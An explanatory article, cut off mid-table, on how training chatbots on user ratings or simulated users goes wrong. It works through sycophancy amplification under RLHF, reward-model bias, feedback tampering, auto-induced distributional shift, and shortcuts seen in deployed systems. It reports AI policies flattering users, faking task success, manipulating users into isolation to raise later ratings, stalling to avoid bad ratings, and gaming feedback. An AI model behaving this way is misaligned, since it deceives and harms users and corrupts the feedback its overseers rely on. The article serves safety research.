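# Safety problems in training dialogue policies on user feedback and simulated users

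## How is a dialogue policy trained on user feedback or simulated users?

A dialogue policy is the part of a conversational AI that chooses what to say next. Formally, it assigns a probability to each possible reply, given the conversation so far. In a present-day chatbot, the policy is a large language model. Developers first train the model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Many then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces replies, each reply receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of reply that received high rewards more likely.

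No rule determines whether a reply is good, so the reward for conversation usually comes from a person's judgement or from a program standing in for it. A developer can pay annotators to rate replies under instructions. The developer can also collect feedback from the users of a live product, by recording whether they press a thumbs-up button or come back the next day. A third option is to write a simulated user, a program (now usually another language model) that plays the user's side of the conversation and sometimes rates it too. Most of the safety problems arise because, with live users and often with simulated ones, the policy is talking to the same party whose reaction becomes its reward.

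### A conversation as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning needs a state, a set of actions, a transition function that determines how actions change the state, and a reward. For a chatbot, the state is the dialogue so far and the action is the next reply. The user's answer produces the next state, so *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) treats the user as the transition function. Often the user also supplies the reward.

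What the user wants is a part of the state that the policy can't observe, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews a decade of telephone and in-car systems built on this model. Much of the uncertainty in those systems came from speech recognition, which got 15% to 30% of words wrong in noisy places. Typed chat removes that source of error, but people still begin with half-formed requests and reveal their purpose gradually. In the experiments of Suh and colleagues, the simulated user starts each conversation with an intent, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, which the policy has to infer.

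The number of turns in a training episode affects whether a reply can be rewarded for its influence on the user's later messages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the standard recipe for language models has no state transitions: the developer draws a prompt from a dataset, the policy writes one reply, and the episode ends when that reply is scored. The reply therefore gets no credit for what the user does next. In multi-turn training it can, because rewards are added up over the conversation or a single score is given at the end. This is a good reason to train over several turns, since a clarifying question can look unhelpful on its own but prove useful two turns later. However, multi-turn training can also reward the policy for steering the user towards a request that is easier to satisfy.

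### The training loop

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored on several reward signals, and the model is adjusted to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights affect how the model ends up responding.

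With simulated users, the training loop runs over whole conversations. Suh and colleagues let the policy and the simulator talk for up to five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of the real conversations in WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot logs. Two other language models then read the transcript and the hidden intent and each give a score from 0 to 10. The average of the two scores is the reward for the whole conversation. The updated policy then holds new conversations, and the cycle repeats until the average reward stops rising.

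People cannot rate every reply sampled during training, so developers who rely on human judgement usually train a reward model to predict the ratings people would give, and use its predictions instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on the heart emojis that users of the company's chatbot left on messages.

Training repeats in rounds, each using fresh conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes two ways to get them. Developers can release the latest policy, collect users' reactions and retrain, or they can run the latest policy against simulated users. Either way, the real or simulated users in each round react to habits that the previous round strengthened. A small change that users happened to like can therefore grow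 over several rounds, even though no one asked for it.

### The objective

Lambert gives the usual target of such training, here in the notation for a single reply:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far and *y* is a reply to it. The policy being trained is π, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it responds to *x* with *y*. The reward is *r*(*x*, *y*), and 𝔼 is the average over conversations and over replies drawn from the policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.

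The second term is the KL penalty. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The penalty is zero if both policies give every reply the same probability, and it grows when the trained policy favours replies that the original would hardly ever have written. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales. Suppose the original model was a thousand times less likely to write a flattering reply than a frank one, and the flattering reply scores one point more. With β = 1, the flattering reply becomes 2.7 times more likely relative to the frank one, but stays rare. With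 β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, which makes the flattering reply about 22 times as likely as the frank one.

A low β, more training steps and choosing from more samples all increase the optimisation pressure, which is how far training pushes the policy towards high-reward replies and away from its starting point. The penalty measures only the distance from that starting point, so it penalises harmful and useful changes of the same size equally.

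### Turning scores into updates

Algorithms differ in how they use the scores. Best-of-*N* selection draws *N* replies to the same message and keeps the highest-scoring one. Lambert uses the term only for choosing an answer when the model is in use, without changing the model, but Han and colleagues train on the selected replies, with *N* = 4 and a KL penalty.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, introduced by Ethayarajh and colleagues in *KTO* (2024), learns from single replies labeled desirable or undesirable. It makes desirable replies more probable relative to the reference model and undesirable ones less probable, with a separate weight for each kind. This suits chat products well because a user gives a thumbs-up to one reply without comparing it to another. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the method suits feedback with many more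 labels of one kind than the other.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which makes several attempts at one task and compares them with each other. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and uses this comparison in place of a second large model that would otherwise estimate how good an average attempt is. Four conversations that score 4, 6, 6 and 8 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation can make a rater's small bias count as much as a large one. If four attempts score 6, 6, 6.5 and 6.5 only because the rater gives compliments an extra half point, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if compliments earned several extra points.

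### From booking systems to chatbots

Young and colleagues credit Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini with the idea, in the late 1990s, of treating dialogue management as a decision problem and learning the policy by reinforcement. The learning algorithms of the following decade needed on the order of 100,000 dialogues, far more than any laboratory could collect from callers, so researchers wrote programs to simulate callers. The policy typically earned 20 points for a successful dialogue and lost one point for each turn. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) released a simulator of this kind for booking cinema tickets. It picked a goal (film, theatre, time, number of people) and counted the dialogue as a success if the system booked a matching ticket within the turn limit. They intended to train the policy on the simulator first and then continue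 with people.

In systems like these, the reward came from a check on the outcome, so a policy could not earn it by flattering a user after booking the wrong ticket. Both groups warned that a policy could still gain reward by exploiting mistakes in the simulator. Asking people directly was already known to be unreliable. Young and colleagues observed that many users say yes out of politeness when asked whether they got everything they wanted.

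Learning from human ratings developed separately. Lambert traces its history from experiments in which people scored a program's actions to 2017 work by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained game-playing agents on human choices between short clips of play. Researchers began applying the approach to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT established the familiar sequence of imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, with paid annotators supplying the comparisons. ChatGPT used almost the same method.

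Once hundreds of millions of people were chatting with such models, their reactions became an obvious next source of training feedback. Williams and colleagues cited companies that were already deploying models, collecting user feedback and retraining on it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update within days. Meta published its work on heart reactions the same year. Simulated users have also returned, now as language models told to act like people. The newer systems mostly lack the earlier check on the outcome, because advice, comfort or an opinion on a short story doesn't produce a result that can be inspected, such as a ticket.

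### Annotators, live users and simulated users

| | Annotators | Live users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost to the developer** | $1 to more than $10 per comparison | Nothing per rating, but few replies receive one | Under one cent per AI judgement, plus the cost of generating the conversation |
| **What the rater has to go on** | Instructions and a transcript, often with two replies side by side; usually no view of what happened afterwards | Their own goal and circumstances; no view of hidden steps, or of harm that appears later | The goal and personality that the developer wrote; a separate judge model may get the full transcript |
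| **What the policy has to go on about the rater** | Little, unless the annotator also wrote the user's messages | Opinions, mood and worries that come up in the chat, and in some products a memory of earlier chats | Hints in the written personality, and any regular habit of the program |
| **Who bears the harm of a bad reply** | Hardly anyone during training, since annotators seldom act on what they rate | The user, and anyone the user's actions affect | Nobody until release |

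At Lambert's 2026 prices, 100,000 human comparisons cost between $100,000 and $1 million, while the same number of AI judgements costs less than $1,000, which explains much of the appeal of simulation. User feedback is free but sparse. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the chatbot messages in Meta's data. Williams and colleagues also stress that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply doesn't compare it with other replies the policy might have given.

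Users know things that annotators cannot, above all what they were trying to achieve, but they may not know whether a reply helped them when they rate it. An assistant that books flights calls other software out of the user's sight, so a user who reads that the booking went through may reward the message before finding out that it did not. Advice about a quarrel or a medicine can feel right on the day and cause harm a month later. Annotators also have trouble judging delayed effects, but they rarely have a personal stake in hearing a particular answer. For that reason, Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, and credits the question to the researcher John Schulman.

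Simulated users make different errors from people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while data from models has little noise and a strong bias. Random disagreement among a thousand people tends to average out, but if a simulated user always responds favorably to the same phrase, that bias remains and a policy can learn to use the phrase. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs with simulated users and with people.

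### Names for what goes wrong

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a company rewards its support chatbot for every case it closes within five minutes. The policy learns to close cases just before the limit, even if the customer's printer is still broken.

*Feedback gaming* is reward hacking in which the policy gets good ratings by influencing or misleading the person who gives them. For example, a repair assistant that has failed to find a fault might tell the laptop's owner that the problem is solved and ask for a rating before the owner restarts the machine. Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if a policy can get positive feedback from them by harmful means. Anyone is gameable about facts they cannot observe, but fewer people will reward a policy for encouraging them to do something they know is bad for them.

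*Sycophancy* means affirming what a user believes or wants when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. For example, a model might praise a user's plan to sell cakes for less than the ingredients cost as bold pricing. Flattery is the mild form, but OpenAI's account of its 2025 update also includes validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The term covers the behaviour whatever its cause, and a model can pick it up from the text it was first trained on. Calling a sycophantic reply feedback gaming therefore also requires showing that it brings in better ratings.

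*Evasion* means avoiding a reply or action that might be rated badly, for instance by refusing, stalling, changing the subject or ending the conversation. Suppose a tenant asks whether the lease allows the landlord to keep the deposit. The lease does allow it, but tenants tend to give that answer a thumbs-down, so the policy keeps asking for details, such as the date of the lease, the size of the flat and the name of the street, until the tenant leaves without rating anything.

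## Why does rewarding approval favour agreement and influence over help?

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that antibiotics will cure her cold. The chatbot agrees, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up. She has misjudged the reply's quality, and training on her rating makes such replies more common. The chatbot could also win her approval by changing her. Over several evenings, it might persuade her that her doctor doesn't take her seriously, after which she gives a thumbs-up to anything that sounds sympathetic. Those later ratings may accurately reflect how she feels, but the chatbot helped to make her feel that way.

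Rewarding approval can cause harm in two separate ways. First, people rate some bad replies too highly, and training amplifies the mistake. Second, the policy changes a user's beliefs, mood or choices in ways that raise later ratings. Better-informed raters would reduce rating errors but do less about influence, because the user's standards have already changed by the time they give a rating.

### How training amplifies a rating error

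Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the amplification for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start from the objective with a KL penalty, but they use β for the optimisation pressure, so their β grows as training pushes harder. In Lambert's more usual notation β is the strength of the penalty, which is the reciprocal: a pressure of 4 is a penalty of 0.25. With β as pressure, the best policy is

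$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(\beta)},\qquad Z(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\big[e^{\beta r(x,y)}\big]$$

Here π_base is the starting policy, and the normaliser *Z* is the average of the weights e^(β*r*).

Let *g* be any bounded measure of a reply's behaviour, such as 1 if it endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* after training is 𝔼_base[*g* e^(β*r*)] divided by *Z*. Subtracting the average before training leaves

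$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{base}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(\beta)}$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So the behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the replies the model would have written anyway, those that show it have above-average weight. The formula applies to length and politeness as well as agreement.

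If the behaviour is either present or absent, the covariance splits into two groups:

$$\text{change}=\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(\beta)}$$

The starting policy endorses the belief with probability *p*₁ and corrects it with probability *p*₀. The average weight e^(β*r*) is *m*₁ among endorsing replies and *m*₀ among correcting ones.

Suppose a starting policy endorses a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreement and 0.5 for correction. At a pressure of 1, *m*₁ is 2.72, *m*₀ is 1.65 and *Z* is 1.97. Endorsement changes by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.07 / 1.97, or about 11 percentage points, and so rises to 41%. At a pressure of 4 it rises to 76%, although the rewards are the same and the rater's mistake is no bigger.

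| Pressure β | Policy that starts at 30% endorsement | Policy that starts at 0.1% endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 41% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.7% |
| 14 | 99.8% | 52% |

The right-hand column shows why a policy that almost never endorses the belief shifts so little. The product *p*₁*p*₀ is largest when the policy is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always does the same thing, so a biased reward has few endorsing replies to strengthen. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates the amplification, which seems right at moderate pressure. But a low starting rate slows the drift without reversing it, because the odds of endorsement grow by the same factor wherever the policy starts. At a pressure of 14, even the policy that began by endorsing the belief one time in a thousand does so about half the time.

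The condition is simpler under weak pressure, because the weight e^(β*r*) is then close to 1 + β*r*. The change is roughly β*p*₁*p*₀ times the mean reward for agreement minus the mean reward for correction. In the example, this gives 10.5 points at a pressure of 1, close to the exact 11.4. A developer could therefore predict the direction of a light round of training from these two means.

Those averages can mislead under stronger pressure, because the exponential gives great weight to rare, very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement always earns 1, while correction usually earns 0 and occasionally earns a lot. Suppose 5% of corrections earn 5, and the starting policy again has 30% endorsement. Agreement has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.25, and a pressure of 0.2 raises endorsement to about 33%. A pressure of 1 lowers it to 12%, because the few high-reward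 corrections now dominate. The reverse case is more worrying. If 5% of agreeing replies are charming enough to earn 5, the rest earn 0, and every correction earns 1, then a pressure of 0.2 reduces endorsement slightly, but a pressure of 1 raises it to 57%. A trial run at low pressure would therefore wrongly suggest that heavier training also reduces endorsement.

The result for best-of-*N* selection has the same form, but only the ranking of the replies matters. If every agreeing reply outscores every correction, the best of four drafts is an agreeing one unless all four are corrections. If 30% of drafts agree to begin with, the selected reply agrees 76% of the time, even if agreeing replies score only a hundredth of a point higher.

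For training with a KL penalty, the formula describes the policy that fully maximises the objective, and real training only approximates that policy. The derivation also treats the reward as a fixed function of the conversation and the reply, so it does not account for a user who changes.

### How annotators' bias becomes reward

Most reward models learn from comparisons between two replies, using the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each reply has a score and that the chance of a rater preferring one to the other depends only on the difference:

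$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The half-point difference between the rewards in the worked example could come from annotators who pick the agreeing reply 62% of the time. At a pressure of 4, the policy trained on their judgements endorses the false belief 76% of the time, more often than the annotators picked the agreeing reply.

Shapira and colleagues measure raters' bias on a given prompt using pairs of replies, one that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. For each pair, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, then average over the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and comparisons are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting ones. A positive average therefore means that light training increases sycophancy.

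A reward model can give agreement a lower average score than correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, because the model has to give the absurd replies very low scores to account for how rarely they win.

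Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and Shapira and colleagues also bound the error that a poor fit can cause. If all the true and predicted preference probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are wrong by two percentage points on average, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22 to guarantee a reward gap in favour of agreement. This corresponds to a preference of about 55.5%, so the guarantee does not cover weaker biases.

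Annotators may prefer agreement with a false claim because they find it kinder to the user or because they share the misconception. The second possibility leads to a conjecture in the paper that ratings should be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person is most likely to hold the mistaken belief. If so, thumbs-up data from live users would be more biased toward agreement than independent annotation. The paper does not test this conjecture.

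In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues measured how often existing reward models score agreement above correction. The prompts come from quiz questions, and in each the user either tentatively suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. Agreement had the higher mean reward on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. The proportion was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

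The gap predicted whether selection increased sycophancy. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, best-of-*N* selection produced more sycophantic answers as *N* grew, and on the others it produced fewer. A checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning also agreed with users' errors more often than the model it started from, but that comparison pools all the prompts, so it is weaker evidence about the mechanism.

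The 30% to 40% figure may not reflect agreement alone. The agreeing and correcting replies came from the same model under different instructions, one of which told it to support the user, so they probably differ in warmth and confidence as well as in content. The experiment did not control for length or intensity of sentiment. Not every prompt contains a real misconception, since one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. It is reassuring that the reward favoured correction on most of the prompts. The same paper derives a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification where it occurs.

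### What preference data rewards

Researchers suspected that ratings were to blame before this theory was proposed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants of the time and looked for its source in the training data. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons and had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a statistical model to predict the human choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

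Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply was preferred, though not always the top one. The effects were small, with no single feature changing the probability of preference by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also raised that probability. The two features favour different replies only when the user is wrong. This fits the later finding that reward models score agreement higher on some prompts where the user is mistaken and lower on others.

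Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's 2023 assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower than the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The test was severe, because the researchers had picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Paid raters usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to someone else's message, so the experiment doesn't show how people rate corrections of their own statements.

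Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the reply it scored highest, from up to 32, made the model less likely to give wrong answers the user had suggested or to repeat the user's errors. Reinforcement learning made the model repeat those errors more often and give more biased feedback on texts the user liked. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be the only cause.

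Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), using a definition that separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. They graded how agreeable each reply was in three collections of human comparisons and counted how often people preferred the more agreeable reply.

| Dataset and raters | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
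|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers acting as the user) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these modest gaps weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The gaps were often largest where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. Still, excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets, close to the 62% in the worked example. The study trained no models on these comparisons, so it doesn't show how much optimising a policy would amplify the gaps.

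Its breakdown by topic is more informative than the averages. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, so the pattern is compatible with the conjecture that people are lenient towards replies to their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and candidate replies, any of which could be the cause. Either way, a developer can't assume that feedback from a chat product will resemble feedback from instructed annotators.

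Newer reward models still have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found sycophancy in five of them, including the leader on a standard benchmark, as well as a bias against hedging. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. An honest but tentative correction is therefore at a disadvantage against a confident confirmation.

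An AI judge can introduce the same error without any human rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for 20 admirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not include sycophancy, yet the instructions for supportiveness rewarded validating the user's views and penalised challenging them. The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO under instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to honour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained to suppress them. The difference had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. The effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

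### Agreement that no rater preferred

A model can be sycophantic even if its raters were unbiased. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the open model OLMo-3-7B before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. They asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then had a simulated user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

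Only 11 training examples, 0.004% of the total, involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to pressure. But in about half of the data, the preferred reply always came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in under pressure. When Blank and colleagues trained on this part of the data alone, the student model's rate of giving in reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

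Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the two teachers' rates of caving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Training students to imitate only the preferred replies from the full dataset raised their rates less than half as much as DPO did, so much of DPO's effect comes from contrasting preferred replies with rejected ones. KTO, which learns from single labels such as a thumbs-up, had an effect at least as large as DPO's.

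This is still amplification of something correlated with reward, but the correlation comes from which models wrote the replies and can arise without anyone approving of agreement. A rise in sycophancy after an update that used people's ratings could therefore have more than one cause, and the way to find out is to retrain without the suspected cause.

### When the policy changes the person who rates it

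So far the rater has been a fixed function, possibly biased but unchanged by the conversation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) drops that assumption by letting a person's score depend on their state *s*, so that *r*(*x*, *y*) becomes *r*(*x*, *y* | *s*). The paper offers a hypothesis, without data, about annotators strained by distressing work. The paper is still right that a shift in the same direction for most raters does not average out, however many ratings a company collects.

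In a chat product, the policy itself can cause such a shift in people's ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) provides some experimental support that ratings can move in this way. Its human study primed participants with different beliefs about what an AI agent could do, and their preferences between its behaviours changed by a statistically significant amount. However, the researchers did the priming, so the result doesn't show that a policy would learn to do it.

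To see how training could teach this, suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister over a loan. He asks a chatbot what to do, then writes again the next day. On the first day, the chatbot's policy can either advise him to ring her and hear her side, or tell him that she has never respected him and that he should stop answering her calls. On the second day, it sends the same sympathetic message in either case. The ratings run from 0 to 1 and are invented for illustration.

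| First-day advice | First rating | His state on day two | Rating of the same sympathetic message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring her | 0.6 | Calmer, back in touch with her | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cut her off | 0.5 | Isolated and resentful | 0.9 | 1.4 |

He rates the bad advice slightly lower than the good advice when he gets it, so a policy trained on one reply at a time would learn to tell him to ring his sister. A policy trained on the total rating would learn to give the bad advice, because it lowers his rating by 0.1 on the first day but raises it by 0.3 on the second. The rating rises because the advice has led him to lose touch with his sister and rate comfort more highly. Having an impartial judge rate the second day's message would remove this gain, since the message is no better than before and the advice hasn't changed the judge.

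Longer conversations make this worse. If his resentment lasts and each further message adds the same 0.3, the bad advice leads by 2.6 points after ten messages. The exponential weighting from the error route also applies here, with the total as the reward and his reactions held fixed. If the starting policy gives the bad advice 5% of the time, a pressure of 4 raises that to about 10% in a two-message conversation and to over 99% in a ten-message one.

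The argument holds only if the policy's advice has a lasting effect on the man and the training method credits the first reply with the later ratings. It also assumes that the calm man's preferences are the ones that count, which is harder to justify when people change their minds for good reasons as well as bad.

### Feedback tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analyse the general problem in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event increases the reward it observes. This definition describes a causal path from an action to a later reward, such as the one through the man's resentment, without attributing desires to the agent.

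They use the term feedback tampering for an agent's influence on how people train or update its reward function. In their example, an agent should collect diamonds in a small grid, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead until the agent passes a user who corrects it. The agent can avoid the user and step on tiles that change which objects earn reward. The highest-scoring plan is to make both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collect both.

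The man in the quarrel acts as the reward function during the conversation, and his ratings may later become training data. If the company uses his 0.9 to train a reward model that has no information about his state, the model learns to give sympathetic messages high scores for calm users too, so influence on one person causes a rating error that affects everyone. This error is a side effect that the objective doesn't need to encourage. The policy usually gets no extra reward for it, because each round of training scores conversations with an existing reward model.

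Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. A repair assistant that falsely reports success tampers with the input, because it corrupts the information the laptop owner judges by but not the owner's standards. They distinguish both from gaming, in which the agent earns reward for the wrong behaviour because the reward was badly designed. Endorsing the woman's belief about antibiotics is gaming, since she already held the belief.

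Their proofs concern agents that learn while acting in the environment where their rewards arise. They expect many of the results to carry over to training on stored data, but leave that for later work. Their method can rule out influencing the user as an instrumental goal if no causal path leads from the action through the user to the reward. If there is such a path, the method shows only that an incentive to influence the user is possible.

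### Auto-induced distributional shift

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training on single replies can fail to remove the incentive to influence users, even though the policy gets no credit for what happens after each reply. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives, caused by its own behaviour. A news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better, by making them more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. Similarly, a chatbot's average rating can rise because its critics leave. If half of its users give 0.4 and the other half 0.8, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.8 once the first half leaves, even though the replies are no better.

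Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise performance, revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn it, and pursued if the learner actually does. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. Their simplest test for reinforcement learning has the same structure as the quarrel. At each step the learner can take an action that gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step, or forgo the gain. A learner trained only on immediate reward should always take the half point, and ordinary algorithms nearly always did.

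Adding population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, changed the result. Each learner still trained only on its immediate reward, but the selection step favoured those that happened to give up immediate reward for more reward later, and large populations often ended up behaving this way. Even without a selection step, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed in three of five runs because it attributed the effect of its previous action to its current one.

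In a simulated news service, population-based training raised accuracy faster but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing an article always increased interest in its topic, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real readers' interests change. It does show that changing the training procedure can increase drift even when the performance measure itself is unchanged. The extra drift appeared only in learners with accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker systems could pass a check that stronger ones would fail.

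Chat companies also use outer selection steps. For example, a company might train several models on single replies, release each to a share of its users, and keep the one with the best ratings after a month. This selects models on their long-term effects, so a model that happens to make its users more dependent or less critical can be chosen, even though its training never rewarded any reply for doing that.

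Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may not act on an incentive to influence people, because it has too little data or capacity or because training settles on another strategy. They add that the incentive depends on how easily the system can affect people and how long a period the training reward covers. Easy influence and a long reward period are both more likely with a chatbot that people consult about their families every day than with one that answers a single question about train times.

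The advantage of bad advice can be detected with a practical amount of data. In the two-message version of the quarrel, the bad advice leads by 0.2 points. If totals vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 50 conversations containing the bad advice would put that lead nearly three standard errors above zero. A policy that gives such advice 5% of the time produces about 50 of them in 1,000 conversations.

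## What shortcuts do policies learn from live users' reactions?

Meta and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have both described shortcuts their models learned from training on real users' reactions. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and Cursor's coding assistant learned to avoid making edits that users might reject. Both shortcuts are cruder than slowly changing what a user wants. Each policy found replies that scored well, or weren't scored at all, because of how its company scored users' reactions.

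### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to leave a heart on it. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal partly because users who left them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. If the share of a new user's first-day messages that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. These are correlations between users, and ten points is 100 times the average message's 0.1% chance of getting a heart.

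Han and colleagues built their reward model from a million chatbot replies, each with up to ten turns of preceding conversation. A random sample of that size would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, so they raised the share of replies with a heart to 10%. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict which replies had received one. On later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when those versions were tested live. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and they expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

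One experiment compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight training gave to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each user was randomly assigned to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hearts per million replies** | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
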